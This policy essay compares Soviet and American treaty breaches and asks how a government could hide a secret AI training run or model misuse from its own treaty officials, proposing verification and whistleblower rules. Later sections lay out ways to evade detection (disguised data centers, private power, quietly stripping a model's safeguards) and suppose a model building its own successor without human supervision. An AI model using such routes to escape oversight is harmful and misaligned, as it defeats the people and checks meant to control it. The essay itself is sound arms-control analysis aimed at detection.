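These burdens were real, but Soviet leaders still behaved much like Koh's speeding driver, except that they hid the violation and continued it. Fear of getting caught is enough to explain that, and the theories of power and self-interest that Koh wants to improve on can easily account for it. The rule also helped create the secrecy, which made obedience less likely because it kept the facts from the officials who might have argued for obeying.

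In January 1990, after ten years of taking the blame for the military's program, the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West a little more about it. This is the best evidence for Koh's theory. He writes that a bureaucracy may press its leaders to start complying with a treaty they are violating, so as to avoid friction with other states. It doesn't matter much whether Karpov acted from principle or was just tired of American complaints, since Koh allows for both.

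Even so, the attempt came only after Pasechnik had defected, and it lasted six days. Koh was right that treaty officials feel this kind of pressure and pass it on, but the episode doesn't support the hope that they will get what they want. He says much less about what happens when another ministry can block them and they don't have the facts to argue back.

### Does this happen only in closed states?

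The Soviet Union was a dictatorship with a censored press. A free press, an elected legislature and independent courts might have exposed or prevented the program, so perhaps the case has little to do with how treaties work in democracies.

Koh can't easily use this defense, because he rejects the idea that only liberal states take international law seriously. In his lecture, he points out that even Libya carefully followed the rules on letters of credit, which banks use to guarantee payment in foreign trade. He thinks how much a country deals with others over law explains its behavior better than whether it is a democracy.

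By that measure, the Soviet Union should have kept the BWC fairly well. Koh could repair the theory by considering which officials deal with outsiders. Nearly all the Soviet contact went through diplomats and a few selected scientists, while the officers who ran the program sat in back rooms and wrote the answers. A rule may influence only the offices that have to deal with outsiders about it. That would explain both the ministry's proposal in January 1990 and Yazov's reaction.

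The objection could still be right even if Koh isn't entitled to make it. Two American cases help to test it. The CIA kept a banned toxin for five years while the officials responsible for the ban knew nothing about it. After 2001, US government lawyers approved brutal interrogations, even though the United States had done nearly everything Koh asks of a state.

### The toxin in the storeroom

Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969 and added toxins on February 14, 1970. Six days later, the National Security Council sent the CIA's director, Richard Helms, a memorandum about toxins. The CIA had worked with an Army laboratory on such materials since 1952. The Army destroyed most of the CIA's stock at the laboratory in 1970, but less than half an ounce of a shellfish toxin ended up in a CIA storeroom in Washington.

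William Colby, the CIA director in 1975, had repeatedly told his staff to report any past activity that might now look questionable. In late April, an officer who hadn't been directly involved told managers about the work with the Army. Investigators looked for records, then searched the agency's storage rooms. On May 20, five years and three months after Nixon's order, they found the toxin in a little-used vault.

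Nathan Gordon, who had headed the CIA's chemistry branch in 1970, had kept the toxin. Colby told the Church Committee that the former branch chief made the decision himself, after talking to the project officer, because the toxin was so difficult and expensive to obtain that destroying it made no sense to him. The officers hadn't told even their immediate superior.

The senators couldn't establish whether Gordon had disobeyed a direct order. Helms and his deputy, Thomas Karamessines, said they had given clear oral instructions to destroy the stock, but Gordon testified that nobody had ever told him of such an instruction. The committee's lawyer recalled Helms's testimony that the National Security Council memorandum was too secret to show junior staff, even those who worked on these materials. By contrast, Edward Schantz, a scientist who had worked for the Defense Department, said someone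 there had spelled out essentially the same order for him.

The order was classified even though the White House had announced the policy in a press release. Senator Frank Church, who chaired the committee, and Leonard agreed that there had been no reason to classify it.

Colby said that "extreme compartmentation" had marked the project from the beginning. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for it, and they kept few records. But Helms told the senators, "Maybe human communication was at fault, but not compartmentation."

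He was partly right. Two days after Nixon's order on toxins, Gordon dictated a draft memorandum about what to do with the stockpile. According to Senator Walter Mondale, it suggested moving the toxins to a private warehouse. So Gordon almost certainly knew about the policy, and circulating the order more widely might not have changed his mind. But compartmentalization helps explain why nobody caught him. An inventory from that month left out the toxin, and few people outside his small group knew enough to notice.

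Leonard's position was close to that of his Soviet counterparts. He told the committee that when he negotiated the treaty in Geneva in 1971, the possibility that the CIA held such materials was not "something that we even thought about". The FBI and the Army were also deceiving Moscow about American weapons while he was negotiating. He said the United States had joined the BWC knowing that it couldn't check on other countries, and it turned out that "we could not know about our own situation" either.

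The two cases differ greatly. The CIA had a few bottles in a vault, while the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of people working in dozens of institutes. Nixon had ordered the American stock destroyed, whereas the Soviet leadership approved its program.

The CIA also hadn't clearly broken the treaty yet. The BWC had been in force for only eight weeks when investigators found the toxin, and members had until late December to destroy old stocks. Church was wrong when he opened the hearings by saying that the agency had kept the poisons for five years after a solemn international commitment. During those years, the CIA officers were violating a presidential order.

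If nobody had come forward, though, the United States would have been in breach by the end of 1975 without its president or its diplomats knowing. Leonard suggested at the hearings that officials sign certificates of compliance, and in January 1976 the heads of all federal agencies certified that they had complied. Without the tip, the CIA's certificate would have been false, but the director could have signed it in good faith. Helms, by his own account, had believed that the Army had destroyed everything.

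Colby's order to report past misconduct therefore reached someone who knew about the work and gave that person a reason to speak, which neither the treaty nor Nixon's order had done. He issued it while Congress and the press were scrutinizing the CIA. Soviet scientists received no such order, and Pasechnik had to leave the country to tell anyone who would act on what he knew.

### The interrogation memos

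The CIA's toxin fits Koh's theory fairly well, because an agency procedure eventually worked. The interrogation memos are harder for him to explain. In his 1998 lecture, he had used the American ban on torture as an example of success.

From 1980, American lawyers sued foreign torturers in American courts, and judges ruled that torture violated American law as well as international law. Congress drew on those rulings in 1992 when it passed a law letting victims sue. Koh says this helped persuade skeptical officials to accept the UN Convention against Torture, which the United States ratified in 1994. So by his standards the United States had internalized the rule against torture, whereas one can argue that the Soviet Union never internalized the BWC.

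On August 1, 2002, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued two memos on how far the CIA could go in questioning suspected terrorists. Jay Bybee, the head of the office, signed them, and John Yoo, his deputy, did much of the writing. One defined torture so narrowly that it excluded much cruel treatment. The other approved specific methods, including waterboarding. Yoo wrote another memo, this one for the military, in March 2003.

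Koh had named the State Department's Legal Adviser as an official with a mandate to keep policy within international law. But the CIA was relying on the Justice Department, whose opinions didn't need the Legal Adviser's signature. The Soviet Defense Ministry could similarly bypass Gromyko. A government that employs treaty experts can still get its legal advice from someone else.

Unlike the Soviet diplomats, the Justice Department's lawyers knew broadly what the CIA wanted to do, gave their opinion before it used the harshest methods, and could have refused to approve them. So those three conditions are necessary for treaty officials to be effective, but not sufficient. The officials also have to be willing to give an answer their superiors don't want.

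Justice Department reviewers disagreed about how badly Bybee and Yoo had behaved. The department's ethics office concluded in July 2009 that they had committed professional misconduct by failing to give "thorough, candid, and objective" analysis, according to Margolis (2010). Document Afterlives, a City University of New York website, quotes the office as saying the memoranda "contained seriously flawed arguments". David Margolis, the career prosecutor who made the final decision, was "unpersuaded" that this was misconduct, according to Truthout's *DOJ Report on Torture Memo*. He concluded that they had shown poor judgment, so the department didn't refer them to the bar authorities that could have disbarred them.

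Margolis was deciding whether two lawyers had broken their profession's rules, which is a narrower question than whether the United States had kept the torture convention. His decision therefore doesn't mean that the advice was sound.

Newspapers published the leaked memorandum on the definition of torture in June 2004, twenty-two months after Bybee signed it. Jack Goldsmith, who by then headed the Office of Legal Counsel, had already decided that its reasoning was unsound, and he withdrew it that month. Goldsmith is a good example of the kind of official Koh has in mind, since he had the documents, the authority and the will to act. But he got the job more than a year after the CIA had started using the methods.

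Nuñez-Mietz (2016), in *Lawyering compliance with international law*, discusses how states may keep a rule because breaking it is difficult in practice, whatever their leaders think of it. Legal advisers can add to the difficulty, because an agency may not want to act without their approval. This also makes a favorable legal opinion valuable. Once the CIA had one, its officers could go ahead with less fear of prosecution.

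### What openness changes

The American cases show that treaty officials can be uninformed or bypassed in a democracy too. They also support part of the objection about closed states. The CIA's toxin stayed hidden for about five years and the torture memorandum for less than two. The Soviet program was in breach for more than fourteen years before Pasechnik told the British about it, and the Russian government admitted it only in 1992.

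This comparison probably makes open states look better than they are, because it includes only secrets that came out, and nobody knows how long the others have lasted. The three secrets also differed in ways that had nothing to do with politics, since a memorandum that circulates among several agencies is harder to keep secret than a bottle in a locked room.

In all three cases, the information came from an insider, and the diplomats responsible for the treaty never uncovered the breach themselves. Open government made the most difference after an insider had disclosed the breach. The Senate held public hearings on the toxin within four months of its discovery. Seven months after Pasechnik defected, Zaikov wrote Gorbachev a misleading letter, and Soviet citizens still hadn't heard of the accusation.

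This supports Koh's full theory more than the part about officials. He always gave a large role to legislators, courts and campaigners, and in the United States they and the press could act on what insiders revealed. His own work for Haitian refugees is another example. He and his students lost in the Supreme Court, which allowed the government to keep turning boats back at sea, but the government changed its policy in 1994 after sustained public pressure.

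Exposure can also do harm. Duroy, in *When intelligence accountability backfires*, argues that the legal justifications states offer for their intelligence work can weaken international law. Soviet diplomats denied that their country had biological weapons but never claimed that the BWC allowed them, so the ban's meaning did not change when the lie came out. The Justice Department's lawyers, by contrast, tried to change what counted as torture. If their definition had survived, later officials could have followed the rule faithfully and still allowed much of what it was supposed to forbid.

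## Could a government hide an AI program from the officials who answer for an AI treaty?

No treaty in force in December 2026 limits how capable an AI system a country may build, or how quickly. Governments are still only calling for one. On December 3, Chris Elmore, answering for the British Foreign Office, told an MP that the G7 foreign ministers had considered AI safety risks in November and that the prime minister wanted an international agreement (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The MP had asked whether Britain and the United States had discussed giving the US government power to halt AI development. On that question, Elmore said only that the two countries talk regularly about AI.

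Nobody yet answers for an AI treaty the way Soviet diplomats answered for the BWC. One AI treaty still has too few members to take effect, and Britain has outlined another agreement. Neither would clearly cover a secret military AI program.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention requires members to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limits on how powerful a system can be.

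The Council of Europe (2026) reports that its framework convention on AI had 21 signatories by June 2026. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three of the organization's member states. At the start of September, the Dutch government's treaty database listed one ratification, by the EU, which isn't a member state (Overheid.nl, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*). Even if all the other signatories had ratified that month, it couldn't take effect before January 2027.

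Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) excludes most of what a secret program would do. Members don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it doesn't cover national defense at all. It also excludes research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy.

The national security clause in the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI requires exempt activities to respect international law and the country's democratic institutions, but it doesn't require a government to tell anyone what those activities are. The defense exclusion has no conditions. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a legal commentary from Opinio Juris, calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption", which is slightly too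 strong given its requirements.

EU law has a similar gap. According to EU Monitor, the EU will carry out the convention mainly through its AI Act, which excludes systems used only for national security, no matter who makes or runs them.

The convention is stricter than the BWC in other ways. Each member must report on what it has done to apply the convention and have an independent body with the powers and expertise to oversee compliance. But that body oversees only the duties in the convention, so it would have no authority over an army laboratory.

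The BWC had no exception for the military, so the Soviet diplomats' assurances were false. Because the AI convention exempts the military, a diplomat could truthfully say that his country was complying while its defense ministry trained the most powerful model in the world, as secretly as the Soviet Union ran its biological weapons program.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain chairs the group in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be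 confident that AI serves good ends and is kept from bad actors.

The announcement doesn't mention armies, intelligence services or state laboratories. A defense ministry that trains its own model is also a developer, so the compact could cover it. But Burnham has been putting his questions to the heads of AI companies, and governments that wanted an easy agreement could read "developers" to mean only companies.

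### Would Soviet methods work for AI?

Suppose a future treaty covers military work and bans training any model above a certain size without declaring it. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Now suppose one government decides to cheat without telling its own diplomats.

A government would have less trouble with a cover story for a secret AI program than the Soviet Union did for its biological weapons. Soviet weapons institutes had to do some real civilian work to make their public cover story believable. A data center could do mostly commercial work and use the rest of its machines for the secret project. The Soviets also needed a second cover story to explain why supposedly civilian institutes were so secretive. A data center wouldn't need one, because companies already use guards and locked doors to protect their data centers and trade secrets.

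Physical traces are harder to hide. A large data center uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, so in that respect it is more like the Krasnoyarsk radar than a vaccine plant. But satellite photographs of the radar also showed which way it faced, and that was enough to prove the violation. A photograph of a data center can show roughly how much computing it could do, but not what its computers are doing.

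This matters less for deceiving diplomats than for deceiving foreign governments. If a foreign government found the building by satellite, it would ask the foreign ministry about it. The foreign ministry would ask the defense ministry, which could answer that the building was a commercial data center. The Inter-Agency Commission handled American complaints in much the same way. The foreign ministry might learn more from the foreign government's question than from other officials in its own government.

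Private companies would make secrecy harder for most states. The Soviet state owned and supplied Biopreparat, but a modern AI program needs advanced chips that only a few companies can design and make, along with cooling and power equipment from many others. These companies' records and employees could reveal information about the program. However, a government can openly buy chips that also have a lawful use, then move or reassign them later.

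An AI program would also move much faster. The Soviet program had to stay secret for years, while a training run takes months. In July 1988, American diplomats asked Moscow where one military institute was. A 100-day training run started that day would have ended about two months before Moscow corrected its answer in December.

The short timescale helps a cheating government, because it has to keep the secret only until the model is finished. A treaty official who discovered the training run afterwards could still report the breach, but the government would already have the model.

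### A hidden training run in numbers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips at about 130 megawatts. At full speed, each chip does roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and a large training run might get 40 percent of that. At that rate, 100,000 chips would do about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

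Newer chips need less electricity for the same work. The 2025 study cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. Over four years, that compounds to about 6.6-fold. The last row of the table applies this factor to the older chips' power draw.

| | Small, slow run | Reference run | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
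| Chips, counted as H100s | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Length | 1,000 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| Total operations | 3.5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^27 |
| Power with 2022 chips | 13 MW | 130 MW | 1,300 MW |
| Power at late-2026 efficiency | 2 MW | 20 MW | 200 MW |

These figures are rough. The efficiency trend may not have held, and better training methods could reduce the number of operations a given model needs. The reference run probably also lags behind the best companies' current work, so the table includes a larger one.

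With new chips, a government could fairly easily disguise the site of the reference run as an ordinary data center. The world had about 500 data centers with a capacity above 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate cited in the 2025 study, and there must be more now. A government could also avoid the public grid. According to the study, some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could perhaps generate the power secretly, and this might be enough even for the run ten times larger.

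The slow run would be even easier to hide, but it would take almost three years. The model might be obsolete by then, and insiders would have more time to reveal the run.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the minimum staff needed for a secret training run. Suppose it takes 1,000 people, including builders, guards, electricians, engineers and researchers. At Vector, about 30 of the 4,200 staff, or 0.7 percent, were cleared to know the program's purpose. At the same proportion, about seven of the 1,000 people would be cleared to know the purpose of the training run.

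Seven seems too few at first. The Soviets could tell a technician that he was growing bacteria for a vaccine, but the engineers training a huge model would know its size, because they would have to choose it and watch over the training for months. Perhaps a hundred or more people would know what they were building.

But the engineers wouldn't necessarily know that the run was illegal. Under this treaty, the breach is the failure to declare the run, and an engineer has no reason to see what the foreign ministry has declared. Managers could tell the engineers that the government had reported the project through a secret channel, or that the treaty exempted defense work. Even Pasechnik, an institute director, learned that the Soviet program breached a treaty only after he defected. So still only about seven people might have to know about both the run and the false declaration.

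Unlike Soviet microbiologists, engineers today could at least read the treaty, because its text would be online in most countries. An engineer who read it might ask whether his own project was on the list.

AI may reduce the number of people who could question or expose a secret program. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration in one leading company's research. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, a secret project will need fewer people and so have fewer potential defectors.

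### What researchers think they could detect

Most proposals for limiting advanced AI depend on finding computers that a government hasn't declared. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls finding these hidden facilities, or "dark compute", a critical challenge. It examines one place a state might put them, underwater, because nobody had seriously studied how to detect data centers there.

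Researchers have proposed several ways to look for a hidden AI program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests satellite and aerial photographs, including infrared ones that show heat. Suppliers' records could also reveal an undeclared site, because a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips. News reports and social media posts about construction could reveal one too. Inspectors could check a declared building against its design for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

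Most of these methods would produce suspicion but not proof. According to the study, photographs and public information would be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. The United States had photographed a base in Sverdlovsk but had no right to inspect it, so it spent years asking about it.

Inspections also have limits, as the first visitors to Biopreparat found. An inspector at a data center could count the chips but might still have to ask the staff how the chips had been used.

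A government might also hide a data center underground. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other structures. Looking for unusual electricity use would help, unless the site had its own generator or used chips so efficient that its power use didn't stand out.

The same study rates human sources highly, including spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international officials. According to the study, this approach could be ready in less than a year. The Soviet case supports the high rating, since an insider revealed what satellites couldn't. But a method that is quick to set up may still be slow to produce anything, as Western governments had to wait until 1989 for Pasechnik.

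A determined foreign government would have a fair chance of noticing signs of a large training run, especially if the project used older chips or built a new site. The cheating country's own diplomats would have a much worse chance, because they have no satellites, don't inspect their own country's buildings, and probably don't read its chip suppliers' invoices.

### When the forbidden act is small

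A treaty might limit only the use of AI models, not their training. Burnham's first guardrail concerns whether people can step in when AI goes wrong, which depends on how they use a model once it is built. A government could break such a rule with a model it had trained legally and declared. It might remove the model's safeguards, give it a dangerous task, or let it develop its own successor without human supervision.

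Some of these changes take little computing. If adapting a model took a thousandth of the computing used in the reference run, 100 H100s could do it in 100 days on about 130 kilowatts, less than many office buildings use. A declared data center with 100,000 of the chips could do it in about two and a half hours, between two legal tasks.

Almost none of the methods for finding hidden computers would help here, because the computers wouldn't be hidden. The 2025 research on verification recommends cameras in data centers because they can show whether someone has moved or tampered with the chips, but they can't show what instructions the chips received. A small team, perhaps fewer than the 30 people at Vector, could do the work in days.

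This case resembles the BWC most closely, because a modified model, like a culture of germs, could be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. The closed legend would also be easy to adapt. Developers and government laboratories have good reasons to test a model without its safeguards, since they need to know how dangerous it would be if stolen. A team building a weapon could call its work a safety test, and most of its members might believe that.

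Letting a model run AI research for months could require as much computing as training does. Such a project might be easy to detect, but it could still be hard to tell that a model was running it, because the developer could honestly report large amounts of "research" without saying how much of it humans had supervised.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

Outsiders already have trouble checking how much AI contributes to AI research, even when a company invites them in. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems and their risks, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Lorica, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys and internal data on the models' performance and the company's computing and staff.

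The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, but it saw performance data on some of those models.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

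A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version on November 27. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for Britain and Ireland, refused a week later in her reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. In a letter with the same title and date, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a reason not to publish something isn't a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee.

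Byrne is right about that if we go by Anthropic's stated reason, which was that rivals would learn its methods. A committee that keeps the report confidential isn't a rival. Anthropic could reply that a document is more likely to leak when more people have it, which was also a Soviet argument for restricting clearances. But Anthropic admits that it has withheld evidence, whereas the Soviet program's managers told Smidovich, when he questioned them, that there was nothing to withhold.

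No one has suggested that Anthropic used the redactions to hide a violation, and no treaty existed for it to violate. But the evidence concerns something that governments may soon want to limit. White mentions in the letter that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed legislation that includes "a speed limit on recursive self-improvement", meaning a limit on how fast AI can help build better AI.

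If a treaty set that limit at twice the earlier pace, METR's central estimate would put Anthropic almost exactly at the limit. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the evaluators analyze the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Even with the complete, unredacted evidence, a foreign ministry couldn't have said for certain whether the company was complying. By contrast, anyone who knew what Biopreparat was making could tell that the Soviet program broke the treaty.

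People with the same private evidence can also disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

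Time is also a problem. METR's 11 weeks would cover more than three-quarters of a 100-day training run, and METR was working with a company that had agreed to cooperate.

### Hiding from the state and hiding within it

A diplomat who tells other governments that no company in his country is breaking an AI treaty could be wrong either because a company deceived the government or because another part of the government deceived him.

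If the company hid the program, the diplomat and his government both want to find it. Once the government suspects something, it has every reason to search the company's offices and question its staff under oath, if its laws allow this. The CIA's shellfish toxin was a similar case, although the people responsible were officials. Their superiors found the toxin within weeks of starting to look for it.

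If the defense ministry did it with the leadership's approval, the diplomat has no such allies. Laws that force companies to report to the government won't help him, because the government already has the information. Karpov was in this position when he circulated his draft in January 1990.

METR's difficulties at Anthropic are an example of the first kind of secrecy. They are evidence of how much a company can keep from outsiders, including a parliament, but not of what a government might keep from its own foreign ministry.

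The two kinds can also overlap. A defense ministry could hire a private company to adapt one of the company's models for secret work. The company's real commercial business would serve as civilian cover, and a few of its employees would hold security clearances. Both the ministry and the company would have reasons to keep quiet, since the ministry would want to protect its secrets and the company would want to keep the contract. The EU's AI Act wouldn't require the company to tell the civilian regulator about a system used only for national security, so the regulator couldn't warn the diplomats either.

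## Which treaty rules would keep those officials informed?

Article IV of the BWC let each government decide how to prevent violations and gave no official the right to ask the army what it was doing. An AI treaty could specify what security agencies must disclose, who may enter secret sites and who signs the declarations. The Soviet record is a useful test of such rules because it shows who would have wanted to evade them and what means they had.

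### A duty to tell the treaty office

Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has to name a national authority to deal with the treaty's inspectors and with other members. An AI treaty could require a similar office, and require military and intelligence agencies to tell that office about any program the treaty might cover before the program receives funding.

American security agencies already have to report some of their most secret work, but they report it to Congress. The Defense Department protects this work in special access programs, which even people with ordinary clearances can't see. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), the defense secretary can "waive" part of the reporting on a program and inform only the two senior members and two staff members of each defense and intelligence committee. The president normally has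 to notify the intelligence committees of covert action abroad within 48 hours of approving it, and before it starts.

Soviet leaders would have used a waiver like this immediately, since they had approved the program and classified it above nuclear weapons. A duty to disclose wouldn't have changed much while they supported the violation. It is more likely to work against people who are hiding something from their own superiors, like the CIA officers who kept the shellfish toxin. But an inventory had omitted that toxin, and a disclosure could have omitted it too.

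A committee of legislators might be harder to stall than an office inside a ministry. Around 1989, a Soviet scientist proposed at a private meeting with American colleagues that each country set up a committee under its parliament to monitor the country's compliance with the BWC.

### Clearance and a right of entry

Somebody has to check what the agencies disclose. A treaty could require each member to give a few treaty officials the same clearance as a program's managers, along with the right to enter any site and read its files.

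Governments often put inspectors inside private businesses. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors present. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites both as precedents for its draft AI treaty. It would be more unusual for diplomats to inspect their own country's army. The nearest Soviet example is the Foreign Ministry's power over nuclear exports after 1982, which worked because an export needed the ministry's agreement.

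Of the rules that operate inside a government, this one would have had the best chance of getting the truth to Soviet diplomats. Smidovich didn't believe that the plant at Omutninsk made pesticides, but he had no way to inspect it. When Western experts got in a few years later, they found signs of illegal work. Smidovich would probably have known what to look for, since he later led UN weapons inspections in Iraq.

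The rule's weak point is that it depends on whoever issues the clearances. In Moscow, the KGB could have delayed them or given them only to officials it trusted to keep quiet. A clearance also brings a duty of secrecy, so a diplomat who learned the truth might have been less free to mention it than Smidovich was to voice a suspicion. The treaty would have to state that treaty officials may report a violation to their minister and to the treaty's inspectors despite secrecy laws.

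### Signatures and witnesses

A treaty could require both the defense minister and the foreign minister to sign each declaration. The American certificates of January 1976, which the head of every federal agency signed, are a precedent.

Soviet ministers already signed papers together, but this didn't make them candid. The Politburo based its instructions for the May 1990 talks with Baker on a note that both Shevardnadze and Yazov had signed. Yazov had already denied the Sverdlovsk accident to his own colleagues, so he would presumably have denied it to foreigners too.

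A second signature could have made the problem worse. In January 1990 Yazov argued that new information would contradict the old denials, and he would have had more reason to argue this if he had signed them himself. The rule would also need to ban substitute signers, because when Shevardnadze refused to sign the reply to the démarche, the program's managers went to Karpov.

It would probably help more if the military's own specialists attended the meetings where another government asks questions. From 1972, American and Soviet officers sat with diplomats on a standing commission that discussed compliance with the missile treaties. On biological weapons, however, General Yevstigneyev gave his answers to Soviet diplomats privately, and the Americans received only the finished text.

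Yevstigneyev would have lied to the Americans too, but they could have asked him follow-up questions. The CIA found enough in the Soviet doctors' 1988 talks to call their story a fabrication, but other listeners believed it, so the questioners have to be specialists. The rule should also cover the scientists who do the work, since a general can rehearse his answers. In January 1991, technical staff at Koltsovo told Western visitors that they were working on smallpox, and their superiors then had to contradict them. The diplomats must also be allowed to stay in the room, or someone like Ogarkov will exclude them from the important part.

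### Reporting to an international body

Scher and colleagues' draft would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith to the treaty's technical body or to another member state. The protection would cover employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials, along with their families. Member states couldn't fire, prosecute or imprison them in retaliation. Secrecy agreements that forbid such reports would be void, and member states would offer asylum and safe travel.

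There is little precedent for this in arms control. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the nuclear inspection system protects an informant from his own government. Asylum has more precedent. A 1949 US law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Scher and colleagues considered payment too, but thought governments might see it as paying citizens to betray their country.

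Pasechnik learned only after he defected that his program broke a treaty, so a reporting channel alone wouldn't have been enough for him. Members would also have to give the treaty's text to everyone who works in the field and explain it, which would cost almost nothing. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet program, and if they had known what the treaty banned, one of them might have come forward before 1989.

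He would still have needed a way to send a message, and the KGB controlled all communications at the institutes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that a cheating state would block or alter such messages. It suggests that every employee visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that an informant doesn't stand out, but notes that this may be impractical for the largest companies.

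Interviewing everyone looks practical for most secret programs. Ten interviewers who work eight hours a day and spend 15 minutes with each person could see 35,000 people, roughly the staff of Biopreparat, in about 110 working days. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers in all. The same ten interviewers could see them in 16 working days.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that international inspectors interview AI staff on neutral ground, with guarantees of safety. It would also let the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, which in the Soviet Union would have put a KGB officer in the room.

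### Inspections that bypass the foreign ministry

Before the first visits to Biopreparat, diplomats spent months negotiating the terms, and the managers used the time to clean up. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. The country would also have to acknowledge written questions within 36 hours and answer them within five days. In 1988 Moscow took from July to December to correct its answer about where one institute was.

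The Soviet military accepted foreign inspectors when its leaders wanted a treaty badly enough. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed thirteen years of inspections at designated former missile plants. At some of them, inspectors could stay at the gates permanently and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile.

Soviet leaders planned to destroy the country's biological stocks because foreign inspectors might come, but the research continued, and Alibek's staff began training workers to give false answers. If Shevchenko is right, the generals accepted the BWC only because it had no inspections, so the Soviet Union might never have signed a treaty that required them. Other governments would then at least not have relied on its promise.

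Scher and colleagues' version has a serious flaw, because the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. They would be the first members of the executive council, which must approve every inspection by consensus. The Soviet Union could likewise block a BWC complaint with its Security Council veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's executive council votes to stop it.

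The draft also allows at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country. At that rate, inspectors would have needed at least two years to visit each of the Soviet program's 40 to 50 facilities once.

### Prosecution at home

In 1974, before the BWC took effect, Britain made developing or producing biological weapons a crime punishable by up to life in prison. A prosecution needed the consent of the Attorney General, a member of the government. That is a sensible precaution against frivolous cases, but it means the law can do little about a violation the government itself ordered.

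The Soviet Union was still only considering such a law in August 1990. The law probably wouldn't have mattered much, because the military prosecutor's office had documents indicating that the Defense Ministry caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but the official explanation was still bad meat.

Criminal penalties are more useful against people who act without their leaders' approval. They also give anyone already involved in a violation a strong reason to keep hiding it. A law could deal with this by exempting people from punishment if they report a violation before investigators find it. Colby's order at the CIA worked partly because he asked people to report what had happened without first threatening them.

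### January 1990 again

Suppose the BWC had included all these rules by the end of 1989, and the Soviet Union had otherwise been the same. Suppose also that the Foreign Ministry had still proposed telling the West that it was investigating the Sverdlovsk accident, and that Yazov had still objected.

| Rule | Where it would help | How the military could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Karpov's office already has a description of the Sverdlovsk institute | It describes the work as defensive |
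| Cleared officials with a right of entry | Karpov can send someone to check Yazov's claim that there was no accident | The KGB delays the clearances, or the institute announces a quarantine |
| Defense minister's signature | Yazov has to make his denial to other governments in his own name | He signs |
| Military staff at consultations | Officers have to answer American specialists directly | It sends a well-rehearsed general |
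| Protected reporting | Karpov can go to the international body | The KGB watches him |
| Inspection at short notice | Britain can use Pasechnik's evidence to demand entry | Soviet diplomats try to block the vote, and the staff remove what they can in a day |
| Criminal liability | Lying in a declaration is a crime | Nobody prosecutes |

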